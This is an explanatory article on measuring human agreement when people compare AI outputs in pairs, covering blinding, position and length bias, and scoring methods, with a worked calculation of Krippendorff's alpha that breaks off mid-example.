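# Krippendorff's alpha and pairwise human judging of AI outputs

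## Judging AI outputs by comparison, and what reliability means

Pairwise comparison is a common way to evaluate AI systems. A person reads two outputs written for the same prompt and says which is better. People often disagree, so researchers report how much they agree, and one measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, devised it for research in which people classify texts. Alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By convention, researchers ask for at least 0.8.

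One prompt in MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 such comparisons, reads, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. Suppose three people read both. Two prefer the long answer because it helps them choose, and one prefers the short answer because the question is a minor one. The pair of answers is an *item*, the three people are *judges*, and the majority's choice, here the long answer, is the *panel verdict*. These votes are invented, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among the items that divided MultiPref's four judges, and attributes the disagreement to length. It reports that the judges preferred different answers on about 39% of MultiPref's items,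 leaving aside those where every preference was slight.

### What the judgements are for

The simplest use of pairwise judging is to compare systems. Researchers count how often judges prefer each system's outputs, then use the win rates to rank systems on a leaderboard or decide whether a new feature helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer in each pair with access to stored facts about the person and the other without. When the model was given ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%, and rated the rest about the same. Memory had no clear advantage, and researchers would not have learned this by testing whether a model can recall facts about its user.

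Developers also train models on the judgements. A reward model gives any output a score, and in the usual method the difference between two outputs' scores determines the predicted probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Training adjusts the scores to fit the judges' choices, and developers then tune a language model to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model's scores tend not to reflect disagreement among the judges. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and a second collection, HelpSteer2, and found that the models favoured one answer about as decisively when the judges had disagreed as when they had agreed, even if the training data included every judge's choice and not only the majority's.

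LLM judges are language models that compare outputs in place of a person, and researchers have to check them against people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The researchers kept five of the six people and scored each LLM judge by how often it matched their individual verdicts. When those five disagree about a pair, an LLM judge cannot match all of them.

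People have to judge these outputs because there is no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't look up whether the necklace answer should have had 356 words or 53. Only the person receiving an answer can say whether they would rather it drew on their stored memories. Much of what people ask of language models is like this. They want advice, an explanation or a piece of writing, several quite different outputs would serve, and which is better depends on what the reader wanted.

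### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which other judges following the same instructions would produce the same data. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) raise the concern that judgements may reflect the quirks of the particular judges rather than properties of the things judged, on which other people could also agree. If three new judges read the necklace answers and preferred the short one two to one, the original panel's verdict would have mainly reflected which judges the researchers had hired.

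Low reliability doesn't necessarily mean that judges were careless, because a measure of reliability counts differences of taste and lapses of attention in the same way. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of items on which judges disagreed and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing for more than one cause per item. Length played a part in 38% of the cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement came from differences of taste or vague prompts rather than judges' mistakes. Sorting the causes also takes judgement, and the three researchers who cross-checked the sorting agreed with one another only moderately. The conclusion still seems right for items like the necklace, where it is hard to say what would count as a mistake.

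Validity is the degree to which the judgements measure the quality they are meant to measure. A teaching handout, *Reliability vs. Validity* (2025), adds that a valid measure represents "the intended, and only the intended, concept". If judges are told to pick the more accurate answer but also reward length, their judgements measure length as well as accuracy.

Judges can agree completely and all be wrong. For example, a prompt might ask when the Berlin Wall fell and why. One answer is long and well organised but gives the year as 1991. The other is two plain sentences and gives the correct year, 1989. Three judges who do not remember the date are told to choose the more accurate answer, and all pick the long one. Three more people who do not remember the date would probably do the same, so the data are reliable even though the verdict is wrong.

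In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that people often agreed on wrong answers. They showed 80 participants step-by-step reasoning that AI models had written on simple arithmetic problems, marked one sentence in each passage, and asked which of four earlier sentences it depended on. To establish the right answer, they had deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and let the model continue writing, to see whether the marked sentence changed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same option, it was right about 40% of the time, though this figure is rough because the test had only 50 questions. Agreement therefore carried some information, since 40% is better than guessing. The task was multiple choice, not a comparison of two outputs.

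Comparisons of AI outputs seldom come with an answer key that would reveal a mistake the judges share, but a second panel of judges can sometimes reveal one. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged each item. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 items on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. If one answer to such an item really is better, two judges agreed on the wrong one.

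The fault can also lie in the material that judges receive. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) discusses tests in which an AI agent deals with customers simulated by another model. Earlier experiments found that simulated customers are more polite and ask more questions than real ones, and that changing the simulator can shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Caban argues that judges could agree perfectly when scoring the recorded conversations and still get a distorted picture of how the agent performs with real customers.

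### Stability, replicability and accuracy

The phrase "would produce the same data" doesn't specify who produces the data again or what the new data should match. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability that differ on these two points.

Stability is whether the same judge makes the same choices when given the same items again. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it only slightly better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The second figure comes from 29 comparisons and could easily be ten points out.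 The researchers still thought the slight preferences were too unstable to use, and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

Replicability is whether different judges, working separately from the same instructions, make the same choices. (Hayes and Krippendorff call it reproducibility.) It depends partly on stability, since a judge who wavers will sometimes differ from the others for that reason alone. It also depends on whether judges read the outputs and the instructions the same way. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. They were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs. Raw agreement, the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that match, was 71.4%. It is higher than the share of unanimous items because a two-to-one vote still contains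 one matching pair of judgements out of three. Replicability cannot be tested this way in the comparisons of answers with and without memory, because each participant judged answers to their own questions in the light of their own life, which nobody else could have done for them.

Accuracy is how well the judgements match a trusted standard, as when Levy and colleagues compared people's answers with what the model did. It falls when individual judges waver, when judges disagree, and when they all share a bias. Tests of stability and replicability cannot detect a shared bias, so the judges who all chose 1991 would score very well on both.

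Krippendorff considers accuracy stronger evidence than replicability, and replicability stronger than stability. He still calls replicability the measure of choice, because testing accuracy requires a trusted standard and these are rarely available. Where one exists, there is little point in asking people to judge, except to test them on a small sample. Stability is easier to test, since it only takes one judge repeating the same judgments later. But it establishes very little, because someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly stable. Hayes and Krippendorff describe replicability, which they call reproducibility, as arguably the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test.

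Researchers often add a few attention checks, items that anyone following the task should get right. Levy and colleagues included three, and 80 of 84 people passed. Such checks are good for catching inattentive people, but they are a much weaker test of accuracy on hard items, since the 80 people who passed were right 29% of the time.

### Conditions for a test of replicability

High agreement is evidence of replicability only if the judgements were made in the right way. One of Krippendorff's requirements is that judges work independently, without discussing the task with one another. If the three necklace judges discuss the answers, the dissenter may give way, and the vote will be recorded as unanimous. A new panel that had not had that discussion would have no reason to reach the same result. Letting judges discuss what the instructions mean, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, produces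 what he calls "deceptively higher" agreement.

All judges must have the same written instructions and no other guidance. Thorough but undocumented training also inflates agreement, because the judges then share knowledge that another research team cannot pass on to its own judges. Training is acceptable if the researchers can describe it well enough for others to repeat it. But a detailed rule can raise agreement while reducing validity. For example, telling the necklace judges to prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct would probably make them agree more, but the study would then be measuring brevity.

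The items have to represent the full range of material that the conclusion is about. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample, or something near it, of items that are independent of one another. Studies of AI outputs often have reasons to depart from this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to screen 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference. That is sensible in a study of memory, but the 68.0% consistency was measured on these pairs, which may be easier to tell apart than ordinary ones. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* used 120 pairs drawn from 20 prompts with six answers each. It arranged each prompt's six answers in a circle and paired each answer with its two neighbours, so every answer appears in two items. A judge's dislike of one answer will therefore affect two items, and the 120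 items carry less information than 120 unrelated ones would.

Finally, other people must be able to replace the judges. Krippendorff wants judges whose qualifications are common enough that researchers can find substitutes, who resemble the people who will rely on the data, and who are numerous enough to reflect the variety among those people; two may be too few. Close acquaintances of the researchers fail this condition, as do people with a stake in the outcome. An agreement figure therefore applies to a particular judge pool, the population from which the researchers recruited. Agreement among experts is a reason to expect agreement from other such experts. Because Jha found opposite winners, there is reason not to extend that expectation to crowdworkers.

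Removing judges afterwards raises the same difficulty. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of its six judges, who agreed with the other five less (0.49) than those five agreed with each other (0.56). Exclusion is right when a judge has plainly not done the task. But dropping someone for disagreeing raises the agreement that the study then reports, and another six people recruited the same way may well include a similar judge.

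## How a blinded pairwise comparison is run

In June 2026, 149 American physicians compared four AI systems' answers to medical questions without knowing which system had written each one. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors, gives better answers than the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The study followed all the usual steps, from choosing questions to converting votes into scores.

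### Choosing prompts and forming pairs

The prompts should resemble what people will ask. Feng and colleagues took theirs from questions that physicians typed into OpenEvidence during one week. They removed follow-up questions, requests for translation or paperwork, and anything that might identify a patient. They then sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties and had a language model lightly reword each one. Physicians judged 620 of these questions, including "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?"

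The source of the prompts can affect which system wins. Doctors may bring OpenEvidence the kinds of question it already answers well. To check for this, the researchers added 187 questions from HealthBench, a public set of medical prompts. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 14.1 percentage points on those questions, compared with 24.7 on questions from its own users. In *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service and found the general-purpose models ahead on several measures. But they also had only 12 physicians, who scored answers one at a time, so the prompts may not explain why the two studies' results differ.

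Each system then answers the prompts under conditions as similar as the researchers can make them. Feng and colleagues sent the questions to the systems with little extra instruction, let the three general-purpose models search the web, and fixed their settings to remove random variation. This approximates what a doctor would get by typing in a question, though instructions tuned to each model might have produced better answers.

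The outputs also have to be paired, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, tested language models in ten Indian languages and compared every model with every other on every prompt. For Hindi, they had 20 models, or 190 pairs, and compared each pair on 20 prompts, for a total of 3,800 items. Feng and colleagues instead drew two of the four systems at random each time a physician received a question. They drew OpenEvidence more often than the others because they mainly wanted comparisons with it, and corrected for this in the analysis.

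### What blinding hides and what it leaves visible

Blinding means hiding from judges which system produced which output. Without it, a physician who likes OpenEvidence might prefer any answer with its name on it. Feng and colleagues removed the vendors' names and displayed both answers in the same typeface and layout. Some studies also hide how a model was used. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) compared stories that a model wrote from a complete set of instructions with stories it wrote as the instructions arrived one by one. The researchers hid both the model's name and how it had received its instructions.

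Judges may still be able to tell which model wrote an answer, because a common typeface does not remove habits such as using bullet points or opening with a one-line answer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, a pattern an observant judge could learn to recognise. Daily users of OpenEvidence may also know its style. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the others. The account holders may have recognised its answers, or they may have signed up because they like answers of that sort. Recognition can't explain the whole result, since physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence by a wide margin.

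Citations can also hint at which system wrote an answer, because systems differ in which sources they cite and how they present them. Feng and colleagues therefore randomly assigned two thirds of the physicians to see only the text of the answers and one third to see the text with its citations. The main analysis used the text-only group, where the blinding was stronger. Hiding the citations removed information that a doctor would use, and it meant asking most physicians which answer had more authoritative sources without showing them those sources.

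Researchers can't hide length without rewriting the outputs. On accuracy, each of the four systems did better when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence's margin was 35.9 points when its answer was longer and 17.2 when it was shorter. Gemini's margins were 6.1 and −25.5. Physicians may have mistaken length for thoroughness, or the longer answers may have been better. OpenEvidence came out ahead even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

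Other studies have also found that people choose longer outputs more often, though sometimes only slightly. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), they did so 52% of the time. Neither figure isolates a preference for length itself, because longer responses usually also contain more content.

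Blinding can extend to the analysis. Feng and colleagues chose their statistical tests in advance, and the person who ran them did not know which system was which. An analyst who knew could unintentionally choose an exclusion rule that helped the system they preferred. One rule in this study excluded 18 ratings that physicians submitted in under ten seconds. Blinded analysis doesn't protect against problems in recruitment, however. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part, although none of the researchers works for the company. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts were nearly twice as likely to respond as those without.

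### Which output comes first

Judges may favour the output they read first, or the one they read last because it is fresher in their minds. Suppose they would prefer system A to system B on 60% of items if position had no effect, but in one judgement out of five they choose whichever output comes first. If A always comes first, it wins all of those judgements and 60% of the rest, or 68% in total. If B always comes first, A wins 48% and appears to be the worse system.

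Researchers can deal with this by tossing a coin for each item to decide which output appears first, or by counterbalancing, which means showing each output first and second equally often. The table gives A's expected win rate over 100 items.

| Order | A's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 68% |
| B always first | 48% |
| Random, with A first on 56 items by luck | 59.2% |
| Counterbalanced, with A first on 50 items | 58% |

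Choosing the order by coin toss favours neither system on average, but luck leaves some imbalance. In 100 tosses, A will typically come first about five times more or fewer than 50, which shifts its win rate by about one percentage point. Counterbalancing removes this error, but a coin toss is usually good enough because the error is small compared with the roughly five points of uncertainty from having only 100 items. With 30 items, the typical shift is nearly two points.

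Neither method recovers the original 60%, because a fifth of the votes don't depend on quality and pull the result towards 50%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) makes the same point about a model trained to score replies, where random order balances the effect of position across examples but leaves it in each score. Its remedy is to score each pair in both orders and separate the effect of position from that of quality. In the example above, the average of 68% and 48% gives A's win rate with position balanced out, and half the difference, ten points, is the effect of position.

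Position can also distort agreement. If two judges with the habit described above compare two equally good outputs in the same order, their shared bias makes their choices match 52% of the time. If they see the outputs in opposite orders, their choices match 48% of the time. A study that shows every judge the same order will therefore slightly overstate how much they agree about quality.

There is little evidence on how strongly position affects people's judgements. In PRIMEAPE, excluding ties, people preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. This could reflect a strong preference for the first response, or the better models could have supplied more of the A responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), judges preferred the second response more often, choosing it in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers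 suggest that judges may have favoured what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

Showing people the same pair in both orders is a better test. Koo and colleagues did this and found that people chose the same position both times on 20% of the pairs, while random clicking would give about 24%. A preference for one position would appear as a gap between how often people chose the first both times and how often they chose the second both times, but the paper gives only the larger of the two figures. Overall, the effect of position on people seems modest, and its direction is unclear. Randomising the order takes very little effort, so it is worth doing anyway.

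### What judges are asked

Judges asked only "Which is better?" must decide what counts. Feng and colleagues asked about five specific qualities: accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. Each had a one-sentence question, such as "Which answer is easier to verify?" The median physician took about two minutes per pair. For PRIMEAPE, judges first worked through five practice examples, and a supervisor checked that they understood the task. The judges then checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice, taking 12 minutes per pair on average.

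Judges may also need instructions on which quality takes priority. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give better answers when given a description of the user's current state, such as how much complexity the person can handle. Judges scored each answer for correctness and for how well it suited that state, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. An answer that failed on correctness could not earn credit for a win, however well it suited the user.

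A forced-choice scale makes judges pick a winner even when two responses are close. In HelpSteer2-Preference, judges said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and could not call them equal. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep judges from staying neutral and make them look harder for differences. The judges had also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the tasks where those scores were equal, they still showed a consistent preference for one response.

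When there is no difference to find, though, judges forced to choose mostly guess. PRIMEAPE allowed ties, and judges used them for 94.6% of comparisons on safety, since most pairs contained nothing harmful, but for only 13.8% on overall quality. Forcing a choice would have done little harm to the overall quality data, but would have made most of the safety judgments guesses.

Judges differ in how close two outputs must be before they call them a tie. When PRIMEAPE's judges compared how natural the responses sounded, they declared ties on 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French pairs, although the prompts were translations of the same 20 questions. The two groups probably used the tie option differently, since it seems unlikely that the French responses were almost all equally natural and the Hindi ones almost never were. These differences affect measured agreement as well as win rates.

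A five-point scale lets judges rate one output as much better than the other, somewhat better, or about equal. Feng and colleagues used one and found that many of OpenEvidence's wins on accuracy were slight. When they counted only "much better" as a win, its margin on accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. Its margin on clinical usefulness fell less, from 29.6 to 19.9. The disadvantage of the scale is that judges can disagree about the size of a difference as well as its direction.

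### How many judges see each item

If only one judge sees each item, researchers cannot measure how far judges agree. PRIMEAPE used this design. A second person reviewed the judges' answers, but that is different from judging the pairs afresh, and Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure agreement. The design is useful when money is short and researchers only want a win rate, because a judgement on a new item usually adds more precision than a second judgement on an old one.

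A compromise is to send some of the items to a second judge. In PresenceBench, two people divided 599 usable pairs between them, and both judged 120 of the pairs, about 20%. This took 719 judgements instead of nearly 1,200. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.959 for correctness and 0.884 for how well the answer suited the user's state, but 0.551 for the overall winner. Nearly every answer scored close to 5 out of 5 for correctness, so the judges had little to disagree about. All the main results depend on the choice of winner, where agreement may have been lower because many pairs were close.

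The second judgements showed this weakness but could not fix it, because one person still decided the winner of each of the other 479 pairs. The study had about 30 pairs per model for each comparison. When models received a description of the user's state, judges preferred the resulting answers more than half the time for all four models, but only three of the eight confidence intervals excluded an even split. Those intervals don't include the uncertainty from which judge happened to get each pair. The researchers plan to clarify the rule for choosing a winner and then have two people judge every pair.

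Sending every item to several judges gives more information about agreement and makes the verdicts steadier. Suppose 70% of the judge pool would prefer one output. A single judge picks it 70% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel picks it 78% of the time, and the majority of a five-judge panel picks it 84% of the time. Watts and colleagues used three judges per item and recorded a tie if all three gave different answers. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people each rate all 620 answers, for a total of 29,140 ratings. The raters scored each answer against a reference instead of choosing between two answers, but a pairwise study could use the same design.

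These benefits depend on judges working separately, as Krippendorff requires. Suppose 60% of the pool would prefer output A, and three judges discuss each item until any judge in the minority gives way. Their recorded answers will always match, whereas any two of them would have matched on only 52% of such items without the discussion. A second panel that reached consensus the same way would agree with the first only 54% of the time.

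Direct tests of discussion among people judging AI outputs are hard to find. In the closest experiment, Koo and colleagues falsely told people that a large majority preferred one of the outputs, and people chose that output in 47% of cases. The researchers compare this with 25% for random choice. A fairer comparison may be with pairs where they added an irrelevant remark about one output, such as that the system likes oranges, and people chose that output in 35% of cases. The gap between 47% and 35% suggests that other people's opinions sway judges, though the two experiments may have used different pairs.

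### From votes to scores

The simplest score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. It can mislead when there are ties, because a system can win less than half of the comparisons and still win more often than its opponent. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, lost 14.7% and tied 40.3%. Counting each tie as half a win, as PresenceBench did, gives OpenEvidence 65%. Feng and colleagues' main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, which here is about 30 points.

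Win rates also depend on the opposition, and a system that mostly meets weak opponents will look strong. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving every system a rating *R* and assuming that the difference between two ratings determines how often judges prefer one system to the other. On the scale that chess players and most leaderboards use, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

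A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The reward models described earlier turn score differences into probabilities in the same way, but they score single outputs rather than systems.

For example, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two entries in a competition for systems that search documents and write answers from them. Human assessors' votes gave them ratings of 1212.8 and 1062.7. The difference is 150.1, so on the usual scale the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^−0.375), or about 0.70. Under the model, assessors would therefore prefer the higher-rated system in about 70% of comparisons where they choose a winner. That system did better on 13 of the 17 topics when the two were compared head to head. The other system had scored higher on a checklist of points a good answer should cover, so the assessors evidently valued something the checklist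 left out.

The model assumes that a single number can describe each system. If A is 150 points above B, and B is 150 points above C, then A must beat C about 85% of the time. Real judges may not follow this pattern, since they may like A's brevity when comparing it with one opponent but dislike it when comparing it with another. The basic formula also does not allow for ties. Feng and colleagues fitted the Davidson model, an extension that does, but treated it as exploratory because of such assumptions.

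### Results of the clinical study

OpenEvidence had a positive win difference on all five qualities, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest on all five in the text-only display. The table shows the win differences Feng and colleagues report for accuracy and ease of verification, in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with citations | Verification, text only | Verification, with citations |
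|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +35.7 | +26.2 | +59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −11.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −9.3 | +0.5 | −20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −15.3 | −18.0 | −5.7 |

Citations more than doubled OpenEvidence's lead on ease of verification. Some increase is expected, because good citations make an answer easier to check. Its lead on accuracy also grew, although the answers made the same claims in both displays. Physicians may have trusted a claim more when they could see a respectable source for it, or the citations may have told some of them which system they were reading. The study can't separate these explanations, so the text-only result is more reliable evidence that physicians preferred what OpenEvidence wrote.

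Physicians agreed with one another between 74.1% and 76.9% of the time, depending on the quality. Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point of each other on the five-point scale, so a physician who called the answers equal agreed with one who called A somewhat better. Two people picking points at random would agree 52% of the time by this definition, which makes the physicians' figures less impressive than they look. The researchers also report weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.09 for ease of verification and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other four qualities. The researchers call the agreement on those four moderate to high, which is generous.

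The agreement figures also use only a small part of the data. Two physicians' ratings were comparable only if they had the same question, the same two systems and the same display. Because of how the study drew its pairs, two physicians who rated the same question had roughly a one in ten chance of also having the same systems and display. The win differences use far more of the 1,156 comparisons, so they can be fairly precise even though two physicians often disagreed about the same pair.

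## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

Agreement of about 75% among the physicians looked less impressive beside the 52% that random answers would have produced. Krippendorff's alpha builds this comparison with chance into a single number. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, which for a choice between A and B is the share of mismatches when judgements of the same item are paired. *D*ₑ is the expected disagreement, the share of mismatches if judgements were paired at random, regardless of item. If 20% of same-item pairs mismatch and random pairing would give 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6, meaning that the judges disagree 60% less than expected by chance.

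### A worked example

Suppose three judges compare outputs A and B on ten items, and one judge skips item 8. The table lists their choices and what each item adds to the calculation.

| Item | Judgements | AA | BB | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | BBB | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | AAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | BBB | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | BAB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
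| 7 | AAA | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | BB | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | ABB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | BBB | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers on the right come from pairing every judgement with every other judgement of the same item, in both orders. Item 3 has three judgements and so six ordered pairs: two AA, two AB and two BA. Each pair gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of judgements on the item. Item 3's pairs each have a weight of 1/2, so they add 1 to each of AA, AB and BA. Item 8 has two judgements, so its two BB pairs each have a weight of 1 and together add 2 to BB.

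The weight makes each item count in proportion to its number of judgements. Without it, an item with five judgements would have ten times the influence of an item with two, because five judgements form 20 ordered pairs and two form only 2.

The totals go into a table that Krippendorff calls a coincidence matrix.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 29 |

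Matches lie on the diagonal and mismatches off it. The row totals equal the numbers of A and B judgements, 13 and 16, which helps check the arithmetic. Of the 29 entries, 6 are mismatches, so *D*ₒ is 6/29, or 0.207.

For *D*ₑ, imagine writing the 29 judgements on slips of paper, mixing them in a bag and drawing two. The probability of drawing one A and one B is

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 13 \times 16}{29 \times 28} = 0.512$$

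The 28 is there because the first slip stays out of the bag, since a judgement can't be paired with itself. Putting the slip back would lower alpha from 0.60 to 0.58 in this example, and the difference disappears as the number of judgements grows. Dividing 0.207 by 0.512 and subtracting from 1 gives 0.60. With only two possible answers there is a shorter route to the same result:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{28 \times 3}{13 \times 16} = 0.60$$

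Raw agreement is higher than alpha, at 79%. Nine items have three pairs of judges each and item 8 has one, and the judges agree in 22 of these 28 pairs. But random pairing would produce matches 49% of the time, so much of the 79% is not evidence that the judges saw the same thing in the outputs.

The labels A and B have to refer to specific outputs. If a study varies the order of the outputs between judges but records their choices as "left" or "right", two judges who saw opposite orders and chose the same output will appear to disagree.

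The coincidence matrix doesn't record who made each judgement, so alpha treats judges as interchangeable. This suits a measure of whether other judges would produce the same data. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses this property to test a language model as an annotator. It mixes the model's annotations with people's and calculates alpha for the combined group to check whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another.

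### Missing judgements

Judges skip items, and large studies often give each judge only a few. Alpha can still be calculated from the items that at least two people judged. A single judgement can't be paired with another, so an item with only one is left out of both *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ. If only one judge had answered item 8, the calculation would use the other nine items and their 27 judgements, and alpha would be 0.57.

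Alpha stays accurate on average when judgements are missing at random. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) simulated studies with 100 items and five or ten judges, then deleted up to half of the judgements. On average, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, was calculated only from items with no missing judgements and was off by more than 20% when half of the judgements were missing.

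Judgements of AI outputs may not go missing at random, though. People are more likely to skip a pair when the choice is hard, and judges would probably disagree on those pairs. In the ten-item example, alpha would have been 0.61 if the absent judge had chosen B on item 8 and 0.48 if they had chosen A, and no formula can recover the missing choice. A study that lets judges skip should report how often they did so, and whether the remaining judges disagreed more on the skipped items than on the others.

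### What values of 1, 0 and below 0 mean

Alpha is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as judgements paired at random, regardless of item. In an example from Krippendorff, two observers, Meg and Owen, sorted ten items into two categories and agreed on six. They used one category for 14 of their 20 judgements, so random pairing would have given 56% agreement, and alpha is only 0.095.

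A negative alpha means that judges disagree more than chance would predict. Two judges who choose opposite outputs on all ten items have an alpha of −0.90. With three judges and only two options, at least two judges must agree on each item. If they split two to one on every item, and A wins half of the items, alpha is −0.29. A slightly negative value may only be sampling error, but a clearly negative one should prompt a check for a systematic cause, such as a judge who has misread the instructions and is picking the worse output.

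Alpha stops being a useful measure of agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If every judge picks A every time, *D*ₒ and *D*ₑ are both 0, and Krippendorff defines alpha as 0. If a single judgement out of 30 is a B, alpha is also exactly 0, although raw agreement is 93%. The reasoning is that such data give no evidence that the judges can tell one kind of item from another. Judges who pressed A without reading would produce the same record as judges who correctly found A better every time.

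### Ordered answers

When judges can say how much better an output is, a disagreement between "much better" and "slightly better" is less serious than one between "much better" and "tie". Alpha takes this into account by weighting each mismatch with a *difference function*, written δ². The general formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{\sum_{c<k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}}{\sum_{c<k} n_c\,n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}}$$

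Here *c* and *k* are two different answers, *o* is their entry in the coincidence matrix, *n* with a subscript is the number of times judges gave the answer in the subscript, and *n* alone is the total number of judgements. The sums include each pair of answers once.

For *nominal* data, where answers are just names, δ² is 1 for any mismatch, as in the example of A and B above. For *interval* data, δ² is the squared difference between two numbers, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. For *ordinal* data, the answers have an order but no obvious spacing, so the distance between two answers is the number of judgements that fall between them on the scale, plus half of the judgements at each of the two answers. δ² is the square of that distance.

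Two invented examples show how much the choice can matter. In each, a pair of judges compares outputs A and B on six items. No judge prefers B on any item, so "much" and "slight" refer to how much better A is.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | much | much | much | much |
| 2 | much | slight | much | tie |
| 3 | slight | slight | slight | slight |
| 4 | slight | tie | slight | slight |
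| 5 | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| 6 | tie | tie | tie | tie |

Ana and Ben disagree twice, each time by one step. Cleo and Dan disagree once, by two steps. Each pair gave "much" three times, "slight" four times and "tie" five times. The ordinal distance from "much" to "slight" is therefore 1.5 + 2, or 3.5. From "slight" to "tie" it is 2 + 2.5, or 4.5, and from "much" to "tie" it is 1.5 + 4 + 2.5, or 8. The squares are 12.25, 20.25 and 64. For Ana and Ben,

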